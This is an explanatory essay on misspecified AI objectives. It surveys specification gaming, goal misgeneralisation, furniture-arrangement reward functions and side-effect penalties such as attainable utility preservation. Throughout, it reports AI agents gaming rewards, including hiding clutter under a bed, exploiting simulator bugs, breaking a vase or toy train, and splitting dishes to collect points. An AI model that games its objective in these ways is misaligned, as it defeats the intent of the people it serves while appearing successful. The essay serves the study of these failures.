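# Classic Examples of Misspecified Objectives in AI, from Furniture Arrangement to Engagement Optimisation

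## From a request in words to an objective a machine can optimise

A misspecified objective is a goal given to a machine in a form that does not match what the person wanted. Most modern AI systems work by optimisation. A designer writes a formula that assigns a number to outcomes, and a computer searches for the behaviour that maximises or minimises that number. People seldom think in formulas. They ask for a clean room or an interesting evening's reading and leave the rest to common sense. Researchers in AI safety have collected many examples of formulas that fail to match the request. They invented some as illustrations, observed others in simulations, and took a few from everyday products.

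### One request, three specifications

Suppose someone asks a household robot to clean the room. Her intended goal is everything she wants from that request, including what she would never think to say. She wants the books put back on the shelf, the passport on the carpet kept out of the bin, and the cleaning finished before the guests arrive.

The designer cannot give the robot all of that, so he writes an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes. Suppose it is −(*n* + 0.1*t*), where *n* is the number of loose objects the robot's camera detects on the floor at the end and *t* is the time in minutes. If there are twenty objects on the floor and the robot does nothing, it scores −20. If it puts each object where it belongs, which takes forty minutes, it scores −4. If it shoves everything under the bed, which takes two minutes, it scores −0.2, the highest of the three.

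Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, writing for DeepMind's safety team in 2018, named three kinds of specification, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants. In this example, the mug should arrive in the right place, in reasonable time, with the mug and everything around it unbroken. The design specification is what goes into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is what the system does. In the room example, the ideal specification is a room its owner would be glad to come home to, the design specification is −(*n* + 0.1*t*), and the revealed specification is a heap under the bed. Misspecification is the mismatch between the objective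 and the intended goal, which people discover in this case by finding the heap.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving a number after its actions, and the objective function is called a reward function. In most other machine learning, the designer minimises an error instead of maximising a reward, which changes little besides the sign of the objective.

The count *n* is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal. There is nothing wrong with using a proxy. Rudner and Toner point out that machine learning has advanced fastest where good-enough proxies were easy to find. For example, "misclassify as few of these training images as possible" works decently for "recognise any image", and "predict the next word" has worked surprisingly well for "give a sensible reply". Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, argues that every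 reward is a proxy, since no function can capture a person's preferences over all actions in all possible states of the world. That seems right, so we should judge an objective by how much damage its mismatch with the goal does once a system searches for high scores, since some mismatch is always present.

Optimisation pressure means how thoroughly a system conducts that search. A robot with a single routine, lifting one object at a time and carrying it to its shelf, would never discover the solution that uses the bed, so the designer's formula could work for years without anyone noticing a problem. A more capable robot does find that solution. Nay cites experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) in which more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward than weaker agents did.

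Goodhart's law is usually quoted as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. The law applies to animals too. Rudner and Toner retell the case of a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handlers gave it fish for bringing them litter. The dolphin stored litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces, exchanging each one for a fish. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies homework to get the marks. Specification gaming is also called "reward hacking".

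### When is a reward wrong?

An ideal specification is hypothetical, so nobody can compare it with the code. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) say that work on misspecified rewards has mostly left the term undefined, and they propose a test based on behaviour.

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount that makes later steps count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its occupancy frequency for a state measures how often it visits that state, with later visits counting for less. An expectation is a limit on these frequencies, made up of a set of states, a relation such as "equals" or "is greater than", and a number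 between 0 and 1. For example, "Never bin the passport" means that the total frequency of all states with the passport in the bin must equal 0.

A person's mental model of a robot and its surroundings may differ from the domain in which the robot acts. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward human-sufficient if, in the person's model, every policy she thinks the robot might choose would meet all her expectations. Such a reward is misspecified if, in the robot's actual domain, at least one optimal policy breaks at least one of those expectations.

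The room example fits this definition. If the designer believes that the robot cannot reach under the bed, then in his model the only way to clear the floor is to put things away, and −(*n* + 0.1*t*) is a good formula. It fails because the robot's arm is longer than he thought. On this account, a formula can be wrong only relative to a given person's expectations and a given world. The definition is also strict, because one bad optimal policy is enough to make a reward misspecified, even if the robot happens to pick a good one. Since only optimal policies count, a robot that doesn't find one can still do fine with a misspecified reward.

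Mechergui and Sreedharan draw a stronger conclusion from an example with two switches. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the switch she believes is safe, which is the unsafe one. So there need not be a single "true" reward that works in both her model and the robot's, and a method that tries to recover one will fail. Her expectation that the robot will reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one still applies in the robot's model.

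But the proof seems to depend on a detail of how this framework assigns rewards. Each reward attaches to an action in a state, and the robot can no longer act in the end states, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If she could reward reaching the safe state, whichever switch led there, one formula would work for both models. The proof still supports a narrower warning that people often reward the steps they believe lead to a result, and that belief may be false.

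### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

"Clean the room" is vague, but a speed limit is about as precise as a request can be. In April 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* at a conference on robots and law at Stanford. To test whether a precise request can be translated into code without losing meaning, they had asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits.

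The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks to work with real speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a second dataset of speed limits along the route. Without collaborating, each wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets for the same hour-long drive. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports.

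The student programmers agreed on the car's speed and the posted limit, but disagreed about matters the law leaves to the officer at the roadside. They had to decide whether a hundred consecutive readings over the limit were one offence or a hundred, whether speeding for longer made the offence worse, and whether to allow the few miles per hour that police usually let go. On hills the car crept over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, so a strict program would fine a driver for speeding caused by the terrain. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the students were asked afterwards whether they would want to drive under their own programs, and all said no except one, who would agree if allowed to build in a personal exemption.

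The range from none to one per reading overstates how far people diverge on identical wording, because some of the spread must come from differences in their instructions. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law, while other students worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. The programmers also had no legal training, but this matters less than one would think. Witt and colleagues found in 2021 that legally trained coders who turned Australia's Copyright Act into code also diverged unless they first agreed on key terms (cited in Bae, 2026, *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*).

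Language models also disagree about how to turn words into formal rules. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), nine models translated ten provisions of EU law into logical formulas, and a solver found every combination of facts on which two formulas gave different verdicts. Of the 304 pairs with enough shared structure to compare, about half disagreed on at least one combination. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act forbids selling police a system that infers race from faces, a question on which the European Commission's guidelines and a civil-society reading also differ. Other disagreements were plain mistakes by one model. The models saw only the text of each provision, whereas a lawyer would have looked up guidance and case law, so the figure may slightly overstate the case for lawyers' pessimism.

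To measure how far a formula differs from practice, Bae compared a coded version of the rule that decides whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise with what listed companies had disclosed about themselves in 10,901 annual cases. Agreement was 83–86 per cent at first, and rose to 89–90 per cent when Bae added one transitional clause. The clause sits outside the main text of the law, so a careful reader of that text alone would have had no reason to suspect the omission.

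A human officer can decide what a rule should mean when an unusual case comes up. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) write in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that code requires its designers to make all such contextual decisions in advance. If 52 people make those decisions, they will make them in different ways.

### Failures that look similar

If a robot drops a cup while trying to put it on a shelf, the problem is incompetence, and a sensible objective gives the robot a lower score. When the objective is misspecified, the score goes up while the outcome gets worse. Comparing the score with the outcome is therefore a decent first check for which problem a system has.

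Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, is harder to spot. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin nearly always sat at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran skilfully to the right end and often passed the coin on the way. The researchers had rewarded what they meant to reward, but reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not distinguish between them. More varied levels might have helped, but a better reward formula would not have. If the researchers had instead rewarded moving right as a simple proxy for finding coins, the same behaviour would have been a result of misspecification.

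### Midas, Wiener and Russell

The standard early example of a misspecified objective is the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food and drink. The myth illustrates a wish granted literally very well, but it leaves out the search that an optimiser performs. The king's trouble begins with the first thing he touches, without anyone looking for clever ways to get more gold.

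In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is what they really want. He had in mind game-playing programs that had learned to beat their makers. The condition about interference matters because a wrong purpose is only a nuisance when the machine's owner can stop and correct it. Most examples of misspecification so far have been of this kind.

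Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed Midas in a 2014 essay, along with the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp, and has since focused on how a machine should respond to such a wish. He told the Future of Life Institute that a good robot would ask the king whether he was sure he wanted his food and relatives turned to gold too, rather than answer "OK, boss". It would also suggest a spoken command for turning chosen things to gold. Russell's remedy is a machine that treats the wish as evidence of what the king wants and remains uncertain about the rest, whereas Midas's would have been to word the wish better.

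### Thought experiments, simulations and products

Midas, the heap under the bed and Nay's automated financial adviser are all thought experiments. In Nay's, a client asks the adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement and gets an extremely risky portfolio. The designers change the objective to the probability of reaching a comfortable minimum, and the next client ends up rich on paper, in assets that no one can sell without making their price collapse. A story like this can prove that the best outcome under a given formula is one the client would hate, but it cannot show that a competent designer would write the formula or that a real system would find the outcome.

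Rudner and Toner mention simulated robots that learned to exploit bugs in their virtual physics, "wiggling" up walls or "surfing" on boxes. An ordinary learning algorithm found these tricks without anyone suggesting them. Such results show that algorithms can find unintended solutions on their own, but researchers often choose toy worlds for their simplicity, and a simulator bug is easy to exploit and has no obvious counterpart in a real kitchen. Engineers also tend to notice behaviour this conspicuous. Rudner and Toner worry more about slow and subtle misspecifications that show up only at scale or after years of use.

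In systems built for real use, the stakes are higher and the evidence is messier. Amazon developed a tool that learned from the résumés of people the company had hired before and gave job applicants one to five stars. It marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and Amazon's engineers took several months to discover this. The case fits the definition well because the tool used resemblance to past hires as a proxy for being a good candidate, but how far Amazon relied on it remains unclear. With social media, the intended goal itself is uncertain. Rudner and Toner treat the spread of extremist content as misspecification because the platforms would "presumably" want engagement (such as clicks and viewing time) without radicalised users. If a company wanted the engagement and did not much mind radicalising users, its objective function was working as specified.

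## Arranging furniture and what a written objective leaves out

Arranging a room is as ordinary a request as cleaning one, and it is easier to quantify because anyone can measure floor space. Researchers in computer graphics and robotics have also written programs that arrange furniture and published their objective functions, so readers can compare an invented example with formulas that people use.

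### Twenty square metres

A woman asks a robot to rearrange her room so that it feels more spacious. The room has 20 m² of floor. Her bed covers 3 m², her sofa 2 m², and her desk and wardrobe 1.5 m² each. The robot's designer uses open floor as a proxy for spaciousness, so the objective function is the floor area, in square metres, not covered by furniture. These numbers are illustrative.

In a normal layout the furniture covers 8 m², so the score is 12. If the robot puts the desk on the bed, the desk stops covering any floor and the score rises to 13.5. If the robot carries everything into the hallway, the score rises to 20, the maximum for this room.

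The obvious response is to require all four pieces to stay in the room. The best solution is then a tower, with the sofa on the bed, the desk on the sofa and the wardrobe on top. Only the bed covers any floor, so the score is 17. The designer adds a rule that every piece must stand on the floor, and the robot tips the furniture on end. If the bed is 2 m long, 1.5 m wide and 0.5 m high, it covers only 0.75 m² when it stands on its short end. With similar assumptions, the sofa covers 0.8 m² and the desk 0.75 m². The wardrobe already stands on its smallest side, so the area it covers doesn't change, and the total score is 16.2.

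Suppose the designer adds a third sensible rule, that every piece must stand the right way up. The furniture now covers 8 m² wherever it goes, so every permitted layout scores exactly 12 and the objective can't be used to choose between them. A room with the wardrobe doors against the wall and the sofa blocking the way in scores the same as a room someone could live in.

So he changes the proxy to count only floor where a person could stand, in one connected area. A comfortable layout might waste half a square metre on a gap beside the bed that is too narrow to stand in, and so score 11.5. Pushing all the furniture into a solid block in one corner wastes nothing and scores 12. The block scores higher even though nobody can open the wardrobe or sit at the desk, because the formula doesn't include whether the furniture can be used.

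The rules excluded the worst answers, and a longer list might be good enough for a robot with few abilities. But each rule excludes only a bad answer that the designer has thought of, and the woman would not have thought of most of the bad answers either. Few people asking for a spacious room would add that they want to keep using the furniture.

### How layout software states the goal

Homes that suit people are often too cramped for a service robot with a wide base. In *Rearrange Indoor Scenes for Human-Robot Co-Activity* (2023), Wang, Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that makes room for the robot while trying to keep the home pleasant for people. It looks for the layout that minimises

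Σ*H* + *β*Σ*I*

on the condition that no two pieces overlap. *H* is the human term. It applies to pairs of pieces that belong together, such as a bed and a nightstand. It is 0 when they stand at the distance most common in SUNCG, a large dataset of indoor scenes, and approaches 1 when they stand at a distance that hardly ever occurs there. *I* is the robot term, which falls as the robot gains open floor and gets better access to the usable sides of the furniture, for example the front of a cabinet. Inside *I*, a further constant, *α*, weighs open floor against access.

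Wang and colleagues set both constants "empirically", presumably by trying several values and keeping the ones that worked. The constant *β* sets the trade-off between the residents' comfort and the robot's convenience, and no measurement of rooms could determine what its value should be.

Wang and colleagues also needed a way to decide which pieces belong together. Nearness alone would pair a bed with any chair beside it, so they combined nearness with data from ConceptNet, a database of how strongly concepts are related. ConceptNet gives near-synonyms such as "desk" and "table" a very strong relation, which would have led the program to treat them as a set, so they replaced the value for synonyms with an average one. This is the same kind of patch as the rule against towers, and they could write it because they had noticed the problem.

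On average, the rearranged rooms gave the robot 14 per cent more accessible space and 30 per cent more objects within reach. Eleven people rated seven of the rooms, before and after, on how natural they looked and how well they would suit daily life. The new layouts tended to get slightly lower ratings. In five rooms the difference was not statistically significant, though with eleven raters that is weak evidence that nothing got worse. In the other two the ratings fell sharply, because the program had turned a bed the wrong way in one and blocked a chair with a desk in the other. The human term measures the distance between related pieces, so a bed can face the wrong way without making that term worse.

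In *Haisor* (2024), Sun, Yang and colleagues used a longer formula. Their reinforcement learning agent slides furniture around a virtual room in steps of 10 cm, and its reward has five parts.

| What the reward covers | Points |
|---|---|
| Overlapping furniture | −80 × the average overlap, where 1 means that two parts coincide |
| Each door or drawer of a piece of furniture | from −5, if a simulated person cannot get to it, to 0, if it opens fully |
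| Free space | 15 × the area where a person can stand, in one connected piece, divided by the floor area that furniture does not cover |
| Getting rid of the last overlap | 20, the first time only |
| Resemblance to rooms by professional designers | 100 × a probability estimated by a neural network |

Several details guard against solutions like the one in the 20 m² example. Without the words "the first time only", the agent could earn 20 points over and over by pushing a chair into a table and pulling it out again. The division in the free-space term removes most of the gain from emptying the room. In the example, the comfortable layout would get 15 × 11.5/12, or about 14.4 points, and the empty room would get 15 × 20/20, or 15 points.

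However, an empty room still has no overlaps and no stuck drawers, which became a problem when Sun and colleagues let their agent delete furniture. They wanted it to clean up after programs that generate rooms, which sometimes put two dining tables in the same spot. To stop the agent from deleting everything, they added a penalty to its reward for each deletion, equal to 25 times the sum of the piece's length, width and height. If those are in metres, the penalty for deleting a desk 1.5 m long, 1 m deep and 0.75 m high is about 81 points. This worked in the cases they show, with the minor consequence that when two pieces overlap, the agent removes the smaller one because the penalty is lower.

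The largest weight, 100, goes to a realism term that is learned from examples rather than written as a rule. Sun and colleagues noticed that a room with its two nightstands in the corners, far from the bed, can score well on overlaps and free space. Rather than add a rule about nightstands, they trained a network to distinguish designers' rooms from copies with randomly shifted furniture, and rewarded the agent for rooms that the network classified as originals. Without this term, living rooms scored 48 per cent for realism instead of 82, while free space hardly changed. The comparison somewhat overstates the full system's advantage, since the network that measured realism had the same design as the one used for the reward, although Sun and colleagues trained it on different rooms.

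They also asked people to rank the results, which is better evidence. Haisor's rooms came first in all eight comparisons, once by a very small margin over a program with a few simple rules. They also ran simulated annealing, a general-purpose search method, on the same criteria. In one set of bedrooms it reduced the number of overlaps, increased the free space and doubled how far the doors and drawers could open, but people ranked these bedrooms last, far below the originals. Of the four automatic measures, only the realism score got worse too, so in this case at least, the learned term captured something that the three written ones missed.

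None of the terms covers the door of the room. Haisor's model of a room has no doors or windows, and it treats the largest connected area as the one people can enter. A layout that blocks the doorway can therefore get the full score for free space. Sun and colleagues list this among the system's limitations.

### One person's taste

A network trained on designers' rooms learns what rooms usually look like, but the woman with the 20 m² room may want something else. *RESPACE* (Bucher and Armeni, 2025) calls its last training stage "preference alignment", but the rewards come from calculations rather than people's opinions. These include counting the 5 cm cubes in which furniture sticks out of the room or overlaps other furniture. *OptiScene* (2025) tunes a layout model with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of outputs with one marked as better, and this produces one model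 for all users.

In *PreferenceScene*, Noh, Lee and Kang (2026) try to learn what a single user wants. They observe that people often cannot list their preferences in advance, but notice problems once they see the room, such as light that is too cold. Their system gets a short request and the names of ten features of the room, such as the flooring or the wall paint. A language model guesses a value for each, and the system builds the room in 3D. The user looks at pictures of it and replies with a few sentences and a score out of 10. The language model then revises all ten guesses, including those the user did not comment on, so a complaint about a cold room might lead to both warmer lamps and warmer wood. After three rounds of feedback, the system produces its final room.

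To measure success, Noh and colleagues gave each simulated user, played by another language model, a hidden profile with one value for each feature. A third model was shown pictures of the final room and chose the matching value from a list. It recovered 89 per cent of the values from rooms built to match the profile exactly, compared with 21 per cent expected from guessing. When the request only hinted at the user's taste, the match rose from 37.5 per cent in the first room to 49.6 in the last, against 43.1 for the best competing system. When the user's description and request revealed about half of the profile, the final match was 56.6 per cent, against 45.6.

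When Noh and colleagues gave the system the complete profile in writing, only 59.4 per cent of the values appeared in the room, less than three points above the earlier 56.6 per cent. Much of the remaining shortfall therefore seems to come from building the room rather than from learning what the user wants. In a separate test, 20 people read the profiles and compared finished rooms. In about 80 per cent of trials, they thought PreferenceScene's room fitted the profile better than a competitor's.

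The users were judging pictures on behalf of imaginary people, though. Someone who lives in a room discovers that a drawer hits the bed, but a user who sees only images may never mention it. Noh and colleagues also studied only one room and one user. If a couple disagreed about the sofa, the objective would need to weigh one person's taste against the other's, and asking each of them for feedback would not determine the weights.

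### The vase and the waiter

In the 20 m² room, the robot gets a high score without making the room feel spacious in any useful sense. An objective can also go wrong when the robot does the task well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer.

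The advantage of breaking the vase can be very small. Suppose that the robot earns one point on arrival, and each step it takes reduces that reward by 1 per cent. If the straight path takes ten steps and the path around the vase takes twelve, the robot gets 0.904 points for breaking the vase and 0.886 for sparing it. The robot breaks the vase for an extra 0.018 points because the formula does not include the vase.

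The designer can subtract points for a broken vase if he thinks of it, but Amodei and colleagues argue that a room contains many different kinds of "vase". The robot might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list and penalise every such disruption. They think the designer should have formalised something closer to "move the box, subject to common-sense constraints". An objective does nothing to protect what it omits, and there is a theorem about how much can be lost this way.

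Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, give a longer list of omissions. Their robot waiter gets one point for every dish it serves at a dining table, with later points worth less so that it works quickly. The robot might track dirt and oil onto the furniture, because it gains nothing by cleaning up. In its hurry, it might knock over a cabinet of wine bottles or slide plates across the table into people's glasses. If the electricity fails, it will keep trying to serve when it should at least get out of the way. It may bring empty plates or food that nobody wants, or divide one dish into several small ones to collect more points.

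Better training would not fix these problems, because a robot that learned the reward perfectly would still have an incentive to behave badly. Shah and Krasheninnikov think designers leave out these preferences because people are so used to having them satisfied. A restaurant owner training a human waiter doesn't mention the wine cabinet either. A designer could tell a robot that understands language to be careful, but Shah and Krasheninnikov's robot is guided only by the points it receives.

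### Penalising change

When a robot dirties furniture or breaks glasses, it changes things it had no need to change. Amodei and colleagues note that knocking over furniture is probably bad in a wide variety of tasks, so one general penalty for side effects might replace many particular ones. We can also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, and an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

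A simple penalty subtracts more points the further the room is from its starting state. Amodei and colleagues object that a robot with this penalty would resist every change, including natural changes and those people make. If someone put a cup on the table, the robot would have a reason to remove it.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in a gridworld, a simulated room made of a small number of squares. A toy train ran around a track in the room, and the agent lost points whenever the room differed from its starting state. The agent immediately broke the train. A broken train stays where it is, which kept that part of the room closer to its starting state.

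A better comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The train would have moved anyway, so the robot is no longer penalised for the train's movement. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot already in the middle of something. If it is carrying a heavy box, stopping suddenly may cause harm. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan counts as constant change in one description and as no change in another.

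Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising the robot's potential influence, so that it would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, which is roughly the amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about its future surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot that wanted to reduce its empowerment might also smash the vase immediately to remove the option of breaking it later.

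Even a good measure of impact would not fully fix the waiter's reward. Penalising impact might protect the glasses, but it would do little to stop the waiter from dividing a dish into four portions, because that hardly disturbs the room. Shah and Krasheninnikov add that impact penalties also discourage effects that people want. A robot asked for coffee might go out and buy some, because making it would affect the water supply and the coffee machine.

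### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a penalty that does not measure physical change directly. One of their examples is a housekeeping robot that should clean a dining room without radically rearranging the furniture. Their method, attainable utility preservation, makes the agent pay for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. The formula is

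*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

where *R* is the reward for the task when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The designer picks *n* additional goals, which need not be things that anybody wants. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward that the agent could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a*. The penalty is the average difference between acting and doing nothing, multiplied by a constant *λ*.

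In the box and vase example, the robot might have one additional goal that happens to give points for water in the vase. If the robot stands still, it could still collect, say, 10 points, but once it has knocked the vase over, it could collect none. With *λ* = 0.1, the robot loses one point for breaking the vase, far more than the 0.018 it gains by going straight. It loses very little for a step to the side, because it can step back. The vertical bars in the formula mean that the robot also loses points for becoming more able to achieve a goal, so it has a reason not to collect tools or access that it does not need.

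Breaking something makes many different goals harder to reach. The method therefore relies on a guess that an agent protecting its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will also protect its ability to pursue the one the designer forgot to write down. If the guess is right, the designer can correct the reward later, while the vase is still intact.

Turner and colleagues tried this in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned points for building patterns of grey cells in certain places or for removing red cells. The grid also contained fragile patterns of green cells, which did not affect the reward. Turner and colleagues measured the agent's side effects as damage to these green patterns, comparing them at the end with how they would have developed if nobody had interfered.

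Training had three stages. For the first 100,000 steps the agent moved at random, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number had no particular meaning, but it became the additional goal. For the next million steps a second network learned how much of it the agent could obtain after each action. For the remaining 3.9 million steps the agent learned the task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

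The results varied by task. In the easiest building task, the agent caused 28 per cent as much damage as one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty, and it earned more reward. In a version with more green cells, it caused 63 per cent as much damage and earned less reward. When it had to remove red cells, it avoided only a quarter of the damage. In the hardest task, where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39 per cent as much damage and earned 11 per cent more reward.

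Judged only on side effects, the simple penalty for any difference from the starting state did better than this in two of the tasks where nothing moved by itself. When the yellow cells were present, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, much as one would expect from Amodei and colleagues' objection.

Turner and colleagues were surprised that one meaningless additional goal worked at all. They suspect that an agent's prospects for different goals tend to rise and fall together. Adding more goals did not bring the improvement they had expected from earlier work. They also found that the penalty's weight must be set carefully, because as they raised it well beyond its normal value, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

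A household robot that broke 39 per cent as many vases as before would be an improvement, but hardly safe. The agent can also do expensive damage while it is still learning. Nor would the formula do much for the woman with the 20 m² room. It might well stop a robot from sawing up her wardrobe to gain floor space, but it puts only a light penalty on actions that are easy to reverse, such as carrying the furniture into the hallway.

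### What an unbroken vase is evidence of

A penalty on change treats all changes alike, whether or not people would mind them. Shah and colleagues try to infer which changes people would mind from the current state of the room. Suppose Alice has lived for some time with a vase in the middle of her floor. If she did not care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now while crossing the room. Because the vase is intact, a robot that arrives today can infer that she has been walking around it and wants it whole.

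They turned this into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It begins with a list of features the researchers wrote by hand, such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on a carpet. Alice's reward gives each feature a positive or negative weight, which the algorithm has to find. It assumes that she chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always takes the best one when it is much better than the others.

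For any set of weights *θ*, the algorithm works out how likely it is that Alice, acting on those weights for *T* steps, would have left the room in exactly the state *s*₀ in which the robot finds it:

*p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *θ*)

The sum runs over every possible past *τ* that ends in *s*₀. The algorithm then gradually adjusts the weights to make this probability as high as possible. If the weight on broken vases is zero, many of Alice's likely routes go through the vase, so an intact vase is improbable, and a negative weight makes it much more probable. Dust would build up on the vase whatever Alice wanted, so the robot learns little about her from it. Finally, the robot adds the inferred reward to the one its designer specified, using a constant to balance the two.

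In the gridworld with the vase, the robot walked around the vase to reach the door, although the specified reward was only for reaching the door. It also left the toy train alone. The algorithm gave carpets a small positive weight only because Alice's likely routes crossed them, but this did no harm.

The method can also infer things that the robot should do. In one gridworld the specified reward was zero everywhere, but two apples lay in a basket near some trees. Apples do not get into baskets by themselves, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted them there, and the robot picked more. In another, the train needed a new battery to keep running, and the specified reward again depended only on the door. One of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the robot put the remaining battery into the train and otherwise stayed at the door. Agents with impact penalties let the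 train stop, because the penalties treated fitting a battery as a side effect.

The most informative failure involved a vase far from Alice's usual route. Alice would never have broken it, whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase gave the robot almost no evidence of her preferences. The algorithm therefore gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot broke the vase, which lay on its own route. Two agents with impact penalties went around it because they did not need evidence about Alice.

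Shah and colleagues fixed the problem by giving the algorithm less information. They had originally specified exactly where Alice started. When they allowed for any starting position, the algorithm also considered pasts in which her shortest path ran through the vase. The intact vase was then evidence that she had avoided it on purpose, so the robot avoided it too. This works because Alice might have broken the vase from some of those starting positions. It would not help with an object that she could not have reached from anywhere, such as a vase on a high shelf that only the robot is tall enough to hit.

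The algorithm also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, an intact vase is only weak evidence of her preferences. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid but tends to miss what it should do, because it infers that someone who picked only two apples in a hundred steps doesn't care much about them.

These experiments took place in very small worlds, where the robot knew the exact consequences of every action and the researchers had already listed the features that mattered, including broken vases. A robot in a real home would have to learn for itself that "broken" is a property worth tracking. The method would also miss some preferences that people don't have to work to satisfy. For example, people want oxygen in the air, but the method would not infer this because they did not put it there.

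A room's current state is also poor evidence of what its owner wants when she is asking for a change. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward will not favour tidiness, even when she has just asked for a tidy room. In the 20 m² room, the owner has left the bed by the wall for years when she could have moved it to the hallway, so a robot could infer that she wants it in the room. By the same reasoning, it would infer that she wants the sofa exactly where it is, even though she has just asked for a new arrangement. Shah and colleagues resolved such conflicts by adding the inferred reward to the specified one, which they regard as a stopgap. They suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from what she wants to keep as it is, or having the robot tell her about the conflict and ask what she wants.

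## Why small omissions can cause large losses

A robot that breaks a vase in its way does limited damage. Some omissions are worse, because the system gains more the further it pushes whatever the designer left out. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of them.

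An omission is dangerous when the system can raise its score by giving up the thing omitted. In the 20 m² room, the robot gained open floor by making the furniture unusable. Similarly, a heating controller that only has to minimise a household's gas bill will turn the boiler off, because room temperature isn't in the formula and every degree less saves gas. Omitting the hall light does no harm, even if the controller runs it, because the light doesn't affect the gas bill. Omitting the boiler's carbon dioxide emissions does no harm either, because they fall along with the bill. The size of the loss also depends on how far the omitted variable can move. With the boiler off, the house cools only to the outdoor temperature, which is uncomfortable in May and could burst the pipes in January.

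### A model with a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises this pattern as a theorem. The paper describes the state of the world by *L* numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person wants more of. Her utility *U*, which measures how good a state is for her, rises with every attribute. The attributes share resources, so beyond some point she can't have more of one without less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. She gives a robot a proxy for *U* that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually moves the world through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

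The smallest case has two attributes, *a* and *b*, with *a* + *b* = 10. The true utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each further unit of either attribute adds less than the one before. The proxy is *a* alone.

| *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the proxy works well, because *a* is scarce and *b* is plentiful. Someone who tested it only up to *a* = 5 would have seen utility rise at every step. By *a* = 9, utility has lost all of that gain. Between *a* = 9.9 and *a* = 9.99, the proxy rises by less than 1 per cent, but utility falls by 2.29, more than twice its gain between *a* = 1 and *a* = 5.

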